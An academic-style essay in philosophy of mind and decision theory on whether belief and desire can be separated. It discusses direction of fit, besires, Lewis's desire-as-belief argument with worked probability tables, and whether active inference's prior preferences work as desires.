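There are two replies to the charge of circularity. The first, from Lloyd Humberstone, is that nobody was trying to analyse the concept of belief, so there is no circle. Sobel and Copp disagree, because Smith offers his account as an answer to the question of what a desire is. The second reply is that a theory can define several states together. Nobody can explain check in chess without mentioning the king, or explain much about the king without mentioning check, but the rules as a whole are still informative. Similarly, a theory could say that a person tends to give up a belief when faced with a contrary appearance that they believe is reliable, provided that the theory also connects these states to the senses and to action.

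Sobel and Copp think a plausible theory would distinguish belief from desire by a variety of roles, including their roles in inference. Their argument seems to show that direction of fit can't be used to define belief without already relying on the concept of belief. This is a smaller problem for someone modeling an agent, because they start with a credence function P and a utility function u and only have to say which of them the evidence changes.

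### Background intentions

Humberstone gave his own analysis in the article *Direction of Fit* (1992). He liked Anscombe's talk of mistakes but wanted to know where the standard for a mistake comes from. His answer is that it comes from the person's own intentions about her states of mind. Write Bp for "she believes that p", Wp for "she wants p", ¬ for "not", and a slash for "given that". Part of what makes her states a belief and a want is that she has these background intentions:

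Belief: Intend(¬Bp / ¬p)

Want: Intend(p / Wp)

So given that p is false, she intends not to believe it, and given that she wants p, she intends that p come about.

The slash can't mean an ordinary "if", because "if not p, then I don't believe p" is logically equivalent to "if I believe p, then p". A woman who believes her front door is locked, and finds it unlocked, could make the second sentence true by locking it, but then she would be using her belief as an instruction. The order of the terms around the slash rules this out. In the formula for belief, the state of the door is given and her belief has to fit it, whereas in the formula for wanting, her want is given and the door has to fit it.

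This is the most exact of the three analyses, but it has serious problems. People don't intend to satisfy all their desires. Someone who has given up smoking may badly want a cigarette without intending to have one. Frost reports that Humberstone accepts this and says "intention" is the wrong word, but doesn't supply the right one. The account also seems to require too much of simple believers, since a dog that believes there is a biscuit in the tin presumably has no intentions about its own beliefs.

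Frost mainly objects that this account is circular too. An intention is itself a state that the world has to fit, so Humberstone explains the direction of fit of belief by taking the opposite direction for granted. The account may also lead to a regress. Humberstone counts intentions among the states that his second formula covers, so each background intention would seem to need another. Gregory (2012), in *Changing direction on direction of fit*, also rejects the account and raises a problem similar to a standard objection to Smith.

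### Is there one relation with two directions?

Gregory's remedy is a better normative account, on which belief and desire differ in their normative relations. Milliken's *In a Fitter Direction* (2008) instead argues that philosophers should abandon the direction-of-fit metaphor, because it oversimplifies the roles of belief and desire and leads people to look for a single fundamental difference that probably doesn't exist.

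Frost goes further and calls the very idea hopeless. If belief and desire really have opposite directions of fit, there should be a single relation, "ought to fit", in which they occupy opposite places:

Belief: ought-to-fit(mind, world)

Desire: ought-to-fit(world, mind)

This would explain why there are exactly two directions, since there are only two ways to order a pair. Frost argues that no "ought" works in both lines. A moral "ought" fails because of desires like the murderer's. An "ought" about what would be good for the person fails for beliefs, because a belief might do her a great deal of good and still be false. The best candidate is a bare standard of correctness, but it is doubtful whether that is a kind of "ought" at all. In an example Frost takes from Gideon Rosen, there is a correct way to play Beethoven's *Hammerklavier* sonata, but a pianist who wants to make her friends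 laugh may have good reason to play it incorrectly.

Even if there were a suitable "ought", it would not apply equally to beliefs and intentions. Anscombe imagined a man who sets out to buy shark tackle in Oxford, where no shop sells it. If he believed that he had bought some, his belief would be false. But if he only intends to buy some, there is no purchase to find fault with. Beliefs and intentions also seem to have different kinds of object, since people believe that something is so but intend to do something. Frost thinks that Anscombe was really contrasting a state, the detective's mistaken thought, with an event, the shopper's mistaken action.

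These are good objections to the claim that belief and desire are mirror images, but two things can differ in a clear and useful way without mirroring each other. A thermometer that reads 40 degrees in a cold room is wrong. A thermostat in the same room may be set to 40 degrees when the boiler can't heat the room that much, and then there is no 40-degree room to criticise. The reading and the setting are still easy to tell apart. Frost says that views based on direction of fit need at least to be reformulated, and for many purposes that may be enough.

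### Differences that survive

One difference that survives all these objections is that evidence can count against a belief but not against a desire, at least when people want something for its own sake. This difference in what evidence can justify is not a matter of degree. How readily people respond to evidence is a matter of degree, and a desire can respond more than a belief. Fred's belief about the rain barely changes with the news, while Sue's desire for a win collapses. If a man both believes and wants it to be true that his team won last night, and then reads that they lost, the score is strong evidence that his belief was false but no evidence that he was wrong to want a win.

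Beliefs and desires also differ in what happens when their content comes true. If a man believes that his aunt will ring on Sunday, and she does, he goes on believing that she rang. If he wanted her to ring, his desire is normally over. This difference is one of degree, because desires vary in how long they last after they are satisfied. A desire for lunch ends once the person has eaten, but a parent's desire for their children to be healthy usually continues while the children are healthy, and may lead the parent to keep them that way.

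Beliefs are also subject to a demand for consistency that doesn't apply to desires. If a woman believes both that her train leaves at nine and that it doesn't, she has made a mistake, and she should check the timetable once she notices. But she can both want a second slice of pie and want not to eat it without making a mistake. As Sobel and Copp say, people often know that their desires conflict, and neither desire tends to eliminate the other. The same difference applies to degrees of belief and desire. Her credence that the train leaves at nine and her credence that it doesn't must add up to 1, so if one rises, the other must fall. Her two desires about the pie can both be strong or both be weak. The demand on beliefs holds even though people meet it only to a degree in practice, since they have contradictory beliefs that they haven't noticed.

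But it does apply to preferences. She is at some fault if she prefers eating the pie to leaving it and also prefers leaving it to eating it. Her utilities already take her conflicting desires into account, and u(eat) can't be both higher and lower than u(leave). The difference in what happens when the content comes true also largely disappears. If she wants the window shut and somebody shuts it, the utility she assigns to a shut window need not change. She stops trying to shut it because there is nothing left to gain by trying. So in a model that uses credences and utilities, answerability to evidence is the only one of these differences that still separates the two.

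## Can a single state be both a belief and a desire?

A man gives blood because he believes he ought to. His belief depends on evidence, since he would drop it if a nurse told him his iron was too low. It also seems to be enough on its own to motivate him to go to the clinic. If so, it is both a belief and a desire. Philosophers call such a state a "besire", a word that *A State of Besire* (2021) traces to J. E. J. Altham.

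Michael Smith argued that besires, single states that are both beliefs and desires, are incoherent. On his dispositional analysis, perceiving that something is false tends to end a belief that it is true but not a desire for it to be true, and one state can't respond in both ways. But a besire could have two contents. For example, a blood donor's state could represent as true that he ought to give blood and also move him to give blood. Seeing that he hasn't given any this year is no evidence against the claim that he ought to, so it needn't end the state. Smith's argument therefore only rules out states that are belief-like and desire-like toward the same content.

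Another reply is that the donor's state may have both directions of fit, but only the dominant one determines what the state can do. On this view, the state is a belief, so its mind-to-world direction dominates and it can't motivate him by itself. An anti-Humean can answer that dominance depends on what the belief is about. The donor's belief has to fit the facts when the question is whether he is right, but when the question is what to do this afternoon, the belief that he ought to give blood requires something of him that the belief that blood is red does not. Without a way to measure dominance, the two sides are just restating their disagreement.

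### Can the halves come apart?

Smith's second objection, unlike the first, can be tested. He says that every supposed besire is a belief and a desire, and that a person could in principle have either without the other. Suppose the donor becomes depressed. He still believes he ought to give blood, and would say so if asked, but he is no longer motivated to do it. If the belief and the motivation were a single state, he should not be able to lose one and keep the other.

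The test shows less than Smith wants. The depressed donor shows that people can have the belief without the motivation, but this doesn't prove that he had two states when he was well. Similarly, a ball's colour and shape can vary independently, but a red ball is still one thing. This hardly matters for a modeller. The first condition for factorisation is that any beliefs could occur with any preferences, and a model that covers the donor both before and during his depression needs separate numbers for his belief and his motivation.

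*A State of Besire* proposes hope as a better candidate for a state that is both a belief and a desire. If a novelist who has sold 20 copies hopes for the Nobel Prize, that hope is groundless, but merely wanting the prize would not be. Hope can also outlast belief. Brown stops believing he will get a raise when his boss says no, but he may go on hoping until he sees his payslip. The paper concludes that hope gives way to conclusive evidence, as a belief does, and survives strong but inconclusive evidence, as a desire does.

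A separate credence and desire would produce the same pattern. Suppose Brown's desire for a raise stays constant, while his credence that he will get one falls from 0.6 to 0.05 when his boss says no, and to 0 when the payslip comes. If people can hope for what they want as long as their credence is above 0, Brown will keep hoping after his boss says no and stop when the payslip comes, just as the paper describes.

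The paper answers with the case of Alex and Vera, who each get a lottery ticket for their birthday. Both want to win and both think it unlikely, but Alex daydreams about what he would buy, while Vera refuses to get her hopes up. Since they have the same belief and the same desire, hope must be something more. That seems right as a description of hope. But if Alex and Vera would sell their tickets for the same price, a model of their choices can give them the same credence and utilities and leave out the daydreaming. If Alex would want a higher price, perhaps because he enjoys the daydreaming, then his utilities differ from hers.

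### Hens, bees and meetings

The donor and the novelist can reason about what they want, but Millikan (1995), in *Pushmi-Pullyu Representations*, looked for mixed states in creatures that may not reason at all. She named these mixed states after the animal in the Doctor Dolittle stories that faces both ways. Her main example is the call a hen makes when she finds food. The call is directive, like an order, because its function is to bring the chicks to the food. It is also descriptive, like a report, because it can only do the chicks any good if there is food there. Its two contents are roughly "come here and eat" and "there's food here".

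On Millikan's view, the hen's food call leads directly to action, and the chick goes where the hen finds food. She denies that the call is a report and an order joined together. A chick that received a pure report would have to combine it with a desire to eat and work out what to do, and a chick that received a pure order to eat would need to know where the food was. Either would take a capacity for inference that a chick may not have. She thinks separate beliefs and desires probably evolved later, from states like the one the call produces.

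She assumes that chicks make no such inference, but cites no experiment to show this. The test of whether the belief and the desire can occur separately suggests one. If a chick that had just eaten ignored the call, but went to that spot an hour later when it was hungry, it would have stored the location without the instruction to go there. Millikan applies similar reasoning to bees. There is evidence that a bee that watches another's dance marks the nectar's location on an inner map. If a bee only ever uses the mark to fly to the nectar, the mark is itself a pushmi-pullyu representation. But if the bee could also use it to plan a route to somewhere else, the mark would be a description with more than one use.

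Millikan finds mixed states in people too. If a woman's brain already contains a plan for her to be in Leeds on Friday, it would be wasteful to store a separate prediction that she will be there. The same representation can get her onto the train and lead her to turn down a dinner in London. What she plans and what she predicts are the same, whereas the hen's call has two different contents. But people's intentions and predictions sometimes diverge. Someone can set her alarm for six, fully intending to go running, and still tell her friend not to wait for her. She is at least an awkward case for the common view, which Millikan relies on, that nobody can sincerely intend to do something without believing she will do it.

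Millikan's examples from social life are more persuasive. A parent who tells a child "we don't eat peas with our fingers" is describing what people do and telling the child what to do, and the child may learn both at once. When the chair says a meeting is adjourned, people expect each other to leave and also start leaving. An adult can separate the description from the instruction, as an anthropologist does when she records a custom without following it. Millikan accepts this, and claims only that the undivided way of thinking comes first and that societies may depend on it.

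Teleosemantic theories, including Millikan's, explain what a representation means by its biological function. In *Teleosemantics and Pushmi-Pullyu Representations*, Artiga argues against Millikan that if these theories count simple representations as pushmi-pullyu, they have to count every representation as one, including an ordinary belief about the date of a battle. That would be a serious problem for Millikan's theory of meaning. It would matter less to the question about chicks, because whether a call leads a chick to act directly or through an inference doesn't depend on which theory of meaning is right.

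### Wanting as believing there is a reason

Gregory's proposal covers all human desires, not just moral convictions. In *Might desires be beliefs about normative reasons for action?*, Gregory (2017) argues that to want to do something is to believe that you have a normative reason to do it, meaning that something counts in favour of doing it. If he has lost his scarf and believes that this gives him a reason to buy a new one, that belief is the same state as his desire to buy one. He compares the words "belief" and "desire" to different names for a multi-purpose penknife. "Belief" draws attention to the state's sensitivity to evidence, and "desire" to its power to motivate.

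Treating desires as beliefs about reasons would reconcile three claims that seem to conflict: judgements about what we have reason to do are beliefs, they can motivate us, and only desires can motivate us. It would also explain why people offered a spare plane ticket to China think about the food, the sights and the weather. Gregory takes this to show that desires respond to evidence about reasons. But a Humean can say that the traveller already wants to eat well, and that evidence about the food changes only whether she wants the ticket as a means to that, so the example doesn't help to decide between the two views. A better test would be a desire for something wanted for its own sake, such as looking at the sea. Gregory has to say that evidence could show someone with this desire that she had no reason to look at the sea, and a Humean will doubt that there could be any such evidence.

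The most obvious counterexamples are people whose wants and judgements diverge. Gregory's Sally knows she has very good reasons to stop smoking but keeps smoking. His Amy is a heroin addict who believes she has very little reason to take the drug but craves it anyway. Gregory answers by separating desire from motivation. He says desires can produce motivation but don't always do so, just as beer can produce drunkenness but doesn't always. On his account, Sally wants to stop, but her desire motivates her too little. Amy may have a weak desire that motivates her too much, or something more primitive than a desire may be driving her, or both. He treats hunger in a similar way. The feeling in the stomach is not a belief about reasons, but it is not the desire to eat either, since someone on a religious fast can have the feeling without the desire.

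These answers are consistent, but they make the theory less useful to a modeller. Utility is supposed to explain what people choose. If Amy takes heroin every day but her desire for it, in Gregory's sense, is weak, then the strength of that desire doesn't predict her behaviour. The modeller needs a separate number for how strongly she is motivated, which can be high even when her belief that she has a reason is weak. Gregory may be right about what the word "desire" means, but his theory makes desire part of the model's belief component, and the model still needs a preference component.

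Animals are also a problem, because a cat seems to want milk without having any views about reasons. Gregory says we could credit cats with a very crude grasp of reasons, or deny that they have desires and say they have only drives. The second option would give people and cats different kinds of motive for drinking milk.

### Lewis's argument

David Lewis tried to prove that a precise version of the idea is false. In *Desire as Belief* (1988) and a sequel in 1996, he considered the claim that a rational person desires something exactly as much as she believes it to be good. Let A be the proposition that the town gets a bypass, and write A°, pronounced "A halo", for the proposition that it would be good if the town got one. Write V(A) for the desirability of A, on a scale from 0 to 1. V(A) is the average value of the various ways in which A might come true, weighted by how likely each is if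 A is true. The claim is then:

V(A) = P(A°)

Lewis's simpler argument, from 1996, goes as follows. If this equation is a requirement of rationality, it must still hold after a person learns something. Suppose she learns that the bypass is going ahead. By Bayes' rule, her new credence in A° should be her old credence in A° given A, so that is also how desirable the bypass should now be to her. But learning A should not change how desirable A is, because V(A) already measured how good things would be if A were true. (This assumption is called Invariance.) So the old and new desirabilities are equal, and therefore:

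P(A° | A) = P(A°)

In other words, A and A° must be probabilistically independent. A person can meet this condition at first and then violate it after receiving ordinary evidence. Suppose she thinks the four combinations in the table are equally likely. A well-informed councillor then tells her that at least one of two things is true: the town is getting the bypass, or it would be good if it did. This rules out the last combination and leaves the other three equally likely.

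| | Before | After learning "A or A°" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bypass, and it would be good | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| Bypass, and it would not be good | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| No bypass, but it would be good | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| No bypass, and it would not be good | 1/4 | 0 |
| P(A°) | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| P(A° given A) | 1/2 | 1/2 |

Her credence in A° is now 1/3 + 1/3 = 2/3, but her credence in A° given A is still (1/3) / (1/3 + 1/3) = 1/2. So if she desires the bypass exactly as much as she believes it would be good, its desirability must be 2/3 now and 1/2 once she hears that it is going ahead. Invariance requires these to be equal. The gap would have been wider if the councillor had told her that A and A° were not both true, because her credence in A° would then have been 1/3 and her credence in A° given A would have been 0.

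Replacing the exact equation with a rough one doesn't help. Hájek and Pettit (2004) note in *Desire Beyond Belief* that the two sides can differ too much to be even nearly equal or proportional. The only exceptions are people whose credences are trivial in some way, for example because they are already certain whether A is true and whether it would be good.

The result concerns only what rationality requires, so some people's beliefs and desires could still in fact be fused. The claim it refutes also isn't clearly anti-Humean, because Smith, a leading Humean, allows that rationality may require people with certain beliefs to have certain desires, as long as the two remain distinct states. Nor does the result directly refute Gregory, because how sure someone is that she has a reason differs from how strong she thinks the reason is. She might be certain that she has a slight reason to buy a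 scarf, but only half sure that she has a very strong reason to see a doctor.

### Letting "good" shift

Hájek and Pettit accept Lewis's proof but point out that it keeps the proposition A° fixed while the person's credences change. If "the bypass would be good" can express a different proposition after she has heard from the councillor, then her credence of 2/3 in the old proposition doesn't matter. This would happen if calling something good meant "I approve of it", because whether that is true depends on the speaker's state of mind. They argue that the same can be true of "right". On some theories, the right act is the one that does the most good by the agent's own expectations, so a change in her credences can change which act is right.

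Lewis anticipated this reply and thought it too easy. After the councillor's remark, the new A° needs a probability of 1/2. No combination of the three remaining cells has that probability, because each cell has a probability of 1/3, but many other propositions do, such as the proposition that a fair coin will land heads. Her credence in that proposition would equal the desirability of the bypass, but the proposition would have nothing to do with whether the bypass is good.

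A theory on which "good" means "I approve" at least supplies a relevant proposition for an agent to believe, but it is hard to see why her credence in that proposition should match the strength of her desire. Someone who mildly wants a cup of tea may be certain that she approves of having one, so her credence is 1 even though her desire is weak.

The reply also makes disagreement hard to explain. On this view, if one neighbour calls the bypass good and another denies it, each is only reporting their own attitude, and both can be telling the truth. Hájek and Pettit answer that people who assume they have similar minds will take a difference in approval as a sign that one of them has gone wrong somewhere, which gives them something to discuss. That may explain why the neighbours keep talking, but one who says the bypass would be bad usually means that the other is mistaken about the bypass.

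### Does learning A change how desirable it is?

Stefánsson and Bradley (2016), in *Desire, Expectation, and Invariance*, reject Invariance instead. They argue that it is inconsistent with the standard form of the decision theory that Lewis was using, which comes from Richard Jeffrey. In that theory, desirability measures how welcome a piece of news would be. News that is certain already, such as that the town either will or won't get a bypass, is no news at all and always has a value of 0. So the values of any proposition B and its opposite have to balance:

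V(B) × P(B) + V(not B) × P(not B) = 0

Suppose an employee would be 10 units better off with a pay rise than without one. If her credence in getting it is 0.1, the news that she has it is worth 9 and the news that she hasn't is worth −1. If her credence is 0.9, the good news is worth 1 and the bad news −9. If she is already certain of the rise, the news is worth 0. The 2015 draft of *Desire, Expectation and Invariance* notes that Jeffrey found a similar thought in Plato's *Symposium*, where Socrates says that nobody desires what he already has.

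The first problem with this reply is that V no longer measures what a model's preference component is supposed to record. When the employee is certain of her pay rise, the news of it has no value to her, but she would still be 10 units worse off without the rise and would refuse to give it up for anything worth less than that. Her preferences between outcomes haven't changed. If we keep the utilities of fully described outcomes fixed instead of resetting the zero point after each piece of news, Invariance holds, because learning A doesn't change the probabilities, conditional on A, of the different ways A could come true.

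A second problem is that rejecting Invariance doesn't save the simple equation. Stefánsson and Bradley show that every version with only two levels of goodness fails even without Invariance. They defend versions with many levels, but only by assuming that the contents of propositions about value are not fixed. So someone who rejects Invariance to keep the equation also needs an A° whose content shifts.

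### Goodness if A is true

The table suggests a simpler repair. Her credence in A° given A was 1/2 before the councillor spoke and 1/2 afterwards, and it will still be 1/2 if she learns that the bypass is going ahead. So we could match desirability to that number instead:

V(A) = P(A° | A)

Huw Price proposed in 1989 that a single state can be both a belief and a desire. Lewis replied that Price's proposal amounts to desiring A to the extent that, if A is true, something objectively good happens. All rational people with the same beliefs would then have the same desires. Campbell (2017), in *Against Lewis on 'Desire as Belief'*, denies that this follows, because what counts as a good outcome could differ between people. But if two people agree on all the facts, and one counts a quiet village as the good outcome while the other counts a fast road, then what they count as good is functioning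 as their preferences.

Campbell also argues that Lewis's original equation, properly understood, already has this conditional form. If so, the table is wrong to treat A and A° as logically independent, and the councillor's remark can't make the two credences differ. This reading requires a proposition whose probability always equals a conditional probability, and Lewis had argued in 1976 that there is no general way to construct one. Campbell answers that philosophers still dispute that result, and that an objection based on it would in any case be a different argument against the equation.

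Broome (1991), in *Desire, belief and expectation*, recommends a version with degrees of goodness, on which the strength of a rational person's desire for something equals its expected goodness. He thinks that Humeans and anti-Humeans should both accept this version, and that neither needs the equation Lewis attacked. Nissan-Rozen (2015), in *A triviality result for the "desire by necessity" thesis*, argues that this version too is consistent with three other reasonable conditions only in trivial cases.

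The reply that fits best with a factorised model comes from Bradley and List (2009), in *Desire-as-belief revisited*. They divide each possible world into its facts and its values, and suppose that a person's credences about the two are independent, so that:

P(facts and values) = P(facts) × P(values)

If A is purely about facts and A° purely about values, then learning facts never changes her credence in A°, and Lewis's equation and Invariance can both hold. The councillor's remark caused trouble because it mixed the two. But then she can't learn from such remarks, or from any fact she takes as a clue to what is good. For example, if she trusts the council's judgement, learning that it has approved the bypass should make her more confident that the bypass would be good. Bradley and List accept that such cases exist, and say we should no longer expect Invariance to hold in them.

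### What mixed states do to a model

A model of a chick whose only response to the food call is to run to it doesn't need beliefs and preferences. A list of signals and the actions they produce would predict the chick's behaviour just as well. The first condition for factorisation also fails, because the chick can't have the information without the instruction. Human customs can cause a similar problem on a smaller scale. If a man joins a queue out of custom, an observer who attributes every action to a belief and a preference may conclude that he values fairness or enjoys waiting.

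Moral convictions are easier to include, because a model can count beliefs about value among a person's beliefs. Suppose the blood donor's credence that giving blood is right, given that he does it, is 0.5. Doing the right thing is worth 10 to him and a free afternoon is worth 4. Giving blood has an expected utility of 0.5 × 10 = 5, so he goes. If a friend convinces him that he owes his free time to his family, his credence might fall to 0.3 and the expected utility to 3, and he would stay at home. If he becomes depressed instead, his credence might stay at 0.5 while the value he puts on doing right falls from 10 to 3. The expected utility would then be 1.5, and he would also stay at home.

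A model that treated his belief and his motivation as a single state could represent his friend's success but not his own depression. In such a model, he could be on the sofa only because he had changed his mind about giving blood, so anyone who relied on it would try to argue him out of his depression.

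## Can predictions do the work of desires?

The besires in the last section were special cases, such as a moral conviction or a chick's response to a food call, but some neuroscientists and philosophers propose something similar for the whole mind. According to their theory, called predictive processing, the brain needs only predictions, and a desire is a prediction that a person makes come true. *Beliefs and desires in the predictive brain* (Yon, Heyes and Press, 2020) quotes supporters who see "no essential difference between goals or desires and beliefs or predictions".

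### Two ways to remove a mismatch

According to predictive processing, the brain constantly predicts its sensory input and compares the prediction with what arrives. It can reduce the difference, called the prediction error, in two ways. One is to change the prediction. If a man expects his coffee to be hot and it tastes cold, he can stop expecting it to be hot. The other is to act. When he reaches for the mug, his brain predicts the sensations of a hand already holding it. His hand is still by his side, so there is an error, and his reflexes move his arm until the sensations match the prediction. Researchers call this second method active inference, a name they also use for a family of mathematical models based on the idea.

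Whether he revises or acts depends on precision, which is the weight his brain gives to the prediction or to the incoming evidence. The handshake robot's single setting is a very simple version of this. Call it k:

new expectation = old expectation + k × (grip it feels − old expectation)

Suppose the robot expects a grip of 80 newtons and meets a hand that grips with 20. If k is 0.1, its expectation falls only to 74 and it squeezes hard, but if k is 0.9, its expectation falls to 26 and its grip goes limp. In the standard way of combining a prediction with evidence, k is the evidence's share of the total precision, so giving the evidence more weight means giving the prediction less.

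The online essay about the robot claims that many human states lie on a spectrum between belief and desire. Its examples include goals people pursue as a means to something else, religious beliefs that lead people to reshape the world, tastes people acquire by eating a food repeatedly, and confidence in a presentation, which helps it go well.

None of these cases needs a state halfway between belief and desire. Wanting something as a means combines a desire for the end with a belief about how to reach it. The speaker's confidence that her presentation will go well may help it go well, but if her audience walks out, she should still conclude that it went badly. Someone who comes to like olives has changed a preference, which the fourth condition for factorisation doesn't allow for, but she hasn't discovered that her earlier dislike was false. The robot would be at a real midpoint if k were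 0.5. Its expectation would then be 50, which is neither the grip it met nor the grip it started with.

Yon and colleagues raise a similar problem for predictive processing. A single state can't represent both that a woman's hand is by her side and that she wants it to be on the mug. Supporters of the theory therefore assume that people give less weight to sensations from a limb while they are moving it. But people can correct a reach in mid-course when something disturbs it, which is hard to explain if they are discounting those sensations. Yon and colleagues accept that some levels of the brain may not separate beliefs from desires, but they think the evidence shows that at least one level does.

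They also point out that people with addictions can expect a drug to be unrewarding and still feel a strong compulsion to take it. This is weaker evidence than the reach, because a supporter of the theory could attribute two predictions to the addict, one about how the drug will feel and one about taking it. The supporter can't give that answer for the reach, because both states are about the same hand at the same moment.

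### The dark room

If people act only to reduce prediction error, it seems they should find a dark, silent room and stay there, since nothing in it would surprise them. This is the dark-room problem. "Surprise" here has a technical meaning, −ln P(o), where P(o) is the probability of an observation o under the person's model, so less probable observations are more surprising.

The usual reply, which Sims sets out in *The Problems with Prediction*, is that only the sights and sounds in the room are unsurprising. Someone who stays there gets hungry, which is surprising if she expects to be fed. If she assigns a probability of 0.9 to being fed and 0.1 to being hungry, her surprise is about 0.11 when fed and 2.30 when hungry. So she leaves to look for food.

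This reply works only if her expectation isn't an ordinary forecast. Gershman (2019), in *What does the free energy principle tell us about the brain?*, points out that someone born into poverty may find it highly probable that she will lack basic goods. If she has been hungry on nine days out of ten, she should forecast being fed with a probability of 0.1, which makes a meal the surprising outcome. In an earlier paper, quoted by Sims, Gershman and Nathaniel Daw ask whether such a person should refuse a winning lottery ticket. Supporters can answer that she also has a deeper expectation of being fed, which her experience doesn't remove. She may have inherited it, since ancestors who spent much of their time starving would have left fewer descendants.

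But if theorists can attribute whatever deep expectations they like, they can explain anything a person does, much as an observer can always find some belief that explains what a vending machine does. Karl Friston, the neuroscientist behind much of this work, partly accepts this objection. His free energy principle holds, roughly, that anything that keeps itself intact behaves as if it were minimising surprise, and he has said the principle is deliberately tautological. Sims notes that natural selection can also look true by definition and is still a useful theory. That is a fair defence of the principle, but it doesn't show whether wanting food is a kind of prediction.

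Junker, Bruineberg and Grünbaum (2024), in *Predictive Minds Can Be Humean Minds*, call this the optimistic version of predictive processing, because the agent goes on predicting a full stomach even when its stomach is empty. They report an objection from the philosopher Colin Klein. A prediction that drives action has to resist evidence, or a thirsty woman could deal with her thirst by ceasing to expect a drink. But if she learns that the water is contaminated, she has to stop predicting that she will drink it. She would need a rule that lets news of contamination, but not a long thirst, change her prediction, and similar rules for almost every other situation. In a model with separate preferences, she only has to change her belief about the water. She still wants to quench her thirst and avoid getting ill, so she buys bottled water instead.

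### Preferences written as probabilities

In 2015, Friston and colleagues introduced a different version, in which an agent compares plans by their expected free energy, G. The agent has a probability distribution over outcomes, C(o), which gives high probabilities to the outcomes it prefers. This is its prior preference. Millidge, Tschantz and Buckley (2020), in *Whence the Expected Free Energy?*, give a formula that can be written as:

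G(plan) = −E[ln C(o)] − E[D(Q(s | o, plan) ‖ Q(s | plan))]

Here o is what the agent will observe, s is the hidden state of the world, and Q is the agent's predictions. E is an average over the outcomes the agent predicts if it follows the plan. D, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much one distribution differs from another.

The first term is high when the plan is likely to lead to outcomes the agent doesn't prefer. The second subtracts the information the agent expects to gain, which is how much the outcome would change its beliefs about s. The agent favours plans with a low G.

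Both terms come from one expression, as *Mind Dreamer* (2026) shows step by step. It starts from the average of ln Q(s | plan) − ln p(s, o). Since p(s, o) = p(s | o) × p(o), the second logarithm splits in two:

G(plan) = E[ln Q(s | plan) − ln p(s | o)] − E[ln p(o)]

If the agent's inferences are accurate, the first average is the negative of the information gain. The last is the preference term, with p(o) in place of C(o). This notation uses p for both a belief, p(s | o), and a preference, p(o). Millidge and colleagues write a tilde over the preference to mark it as what ought to happen.

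"Whence the Expected Free Energy?" shows that the information-seeking term in expected free energy doesn't follow just from minimising free energy in the future. The extension that the paper treats as most natural discourages exploration. So a modeller who uses expected free energy to explain why people leave dark rooms out of curiosity has added that curiosity as an assumption.

Gershman notes that prior preferences amount to setting the utility of an outcome equal to the logarithm of its prior probability. If C gives being fed 0.9 and being hungry 0.1, then:

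u(fed) − u(hungry) = ln 0.9 − ln 0.1 = ln 9 ≈ 2.2

Suppose a woman with these preferences has time to try one café. The familiar one has food left on six evenings out of ten, at random, so a visit teaches her nothing new about it. The new one either always serves food at this hour or never does, and her credence in each is 0.5. The hidden state s is whether the new café serves food at this hour.

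| | Familiar café | New café |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chance of a meal | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Preference term, −E[ln C(o)] | 0.98 | 1.20 |
| Expected information gain | 0 | 0.69 |
| G (lower is better) | 0.98 | 0.51 |

The preference term alone favours the familiar café by 0.1 × 2.2 = 0.22, the same advantage expected utility theory would give it. But visiting the new café would settle a question on which she is evenly divided. Settling it is worth ln 2, or about 0.69, so she goes there instead.

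In ordinary decision theory, she would value this information only if she could use it, for example to choose where to eat tomorrow. Gershman points out that an agent who faces a series of decisions will want information for this reason, without any special term for information. The formula for G gives the information the same value even if she is leaving town tonight.

The information term also makes the unit of utility matter, so scaling up all her utilities can change her choice. She chooses the familiar café only when 0.1 × ln r is more than ln 2, where r is the ratio of C(fed) to C(hungry). This means r has to be more than 2¹⁰, or 1,024, so at 9 to 1 she still chooses the unfamiliar café.

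Another, stranger difference appears when the agent can observe the state of the world directly. *Reward Maximisation through Discrete Active Inference* (Da Costa, Sajid and colleagues, 2020) defines G in that case as the divergence between the predicted distribution and the preferred one, C, so the agent tries to match C. If C gives "fed" a probability of 0.9 and "hungry" 0.1, a plan that guarantees a meal has a G of ln(1/0.9), or about 0.11. A plan that leaves her hungry one time in ten matches C exactly and has a G of 0, so she prefers it to the guaranteed meal, which somebody who just wanted to be fed would take. She prefers the riskier plan because finding out whether she has eaten now counts as information, and a guaranteed meal provides none.

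Da Costa and colleagues show that the agent does maximise reward if C puts all its weight on the outcomes with the most reward. Even then, the standard method reliably finds the best actions only when it plans one step ahead. A more elaborate, recursive method can do so over any finite number of steps. A prior preference of 0.9 therefore acts like a utility in the preference term, but the agent as a whole need not maximise that utility.

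### Which distributions does evidence change?

When the woman sets off for the new café, C gives being fed a probability of 0.9 and her prediction Q gives it 0.5. Only Q is a forecast of whether she will eat tonight, so she has made no mistake. Her credences would be inconsistent if C were a forecast too.

The difference between them lies in how the model responds to observations. Junker and colleagues describe the standard models, which keep three sets of numbers in separate tables called A, B and C:

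| Part of the model | What it represents | Effect of an observation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Q(s) | Which state the world is in now | Changes it |
| A | How likely each observation is in each state | Changes it, if the agent is learning |
| B | How each plan changes the state | Changes it, if the agent is learning |
| C | Which outcomes the agent prefers | Normally none |

They imagine an agent that prefers seeing red to seeing blue but lives in a world where everything is blue. If the agent learns by counting, and starts as if it had already seen one red thing and one blue thing, it first predicts blue with probability 1/2. After 20 blue observations, it predicts blue with probability 21/22, or about 0.95, but its prior preference for red is still 0.9. It knows that its surroundings are blue, and it would leave for somewhere red if it could.

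Now suppose observations update C by the same rule. A preference of 0.9 for red might start as nine red counts and one blue. After 20 blue observations, the counts are nine red and 21 blue, so C(red) falls to 0.3. The difference in utility between red and blue falls from 2.2 to ln(0.3/0.7), or about −0.85, so the agent now prefers blue only because it has seen blue so often.

Noor Sajid and colleagues built agents that learn their preferences in this way. According to Junker and colleagues, the simulations showed that an agent that meets obstacles more often than its goal learns to seek out obstacles. Junker and colleagues compare it to a diner who orders at random, notices that she has had spaghetti slightly more often than anything else, concludes that she likes it, and eats it for the rest of her life. Real diners can tell after one bite that they don't like something. This example also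 shows that, to be a preference, C has to be protected from the evidence that changes the other tables, as well as stored in its own table.

Some supporters of active inference still describe C as a belief. *From self-organizing systems to subjective temporal extension* (2024) calls organisms self-fulfilling prophecies because they presuppose their preferred observations and act to bring them about. Junker and colleagues reply that in this literature "belief" is a technical term for a probability distribution, whose direction of fit depends on how the agent uses it. Since C guides action and doesn't change with the agent's beliefs about the world, they count it as a desire. They report that Smith, Ramstead and Kiefer (2022) also found states in the expected free energy formula that function as desires.

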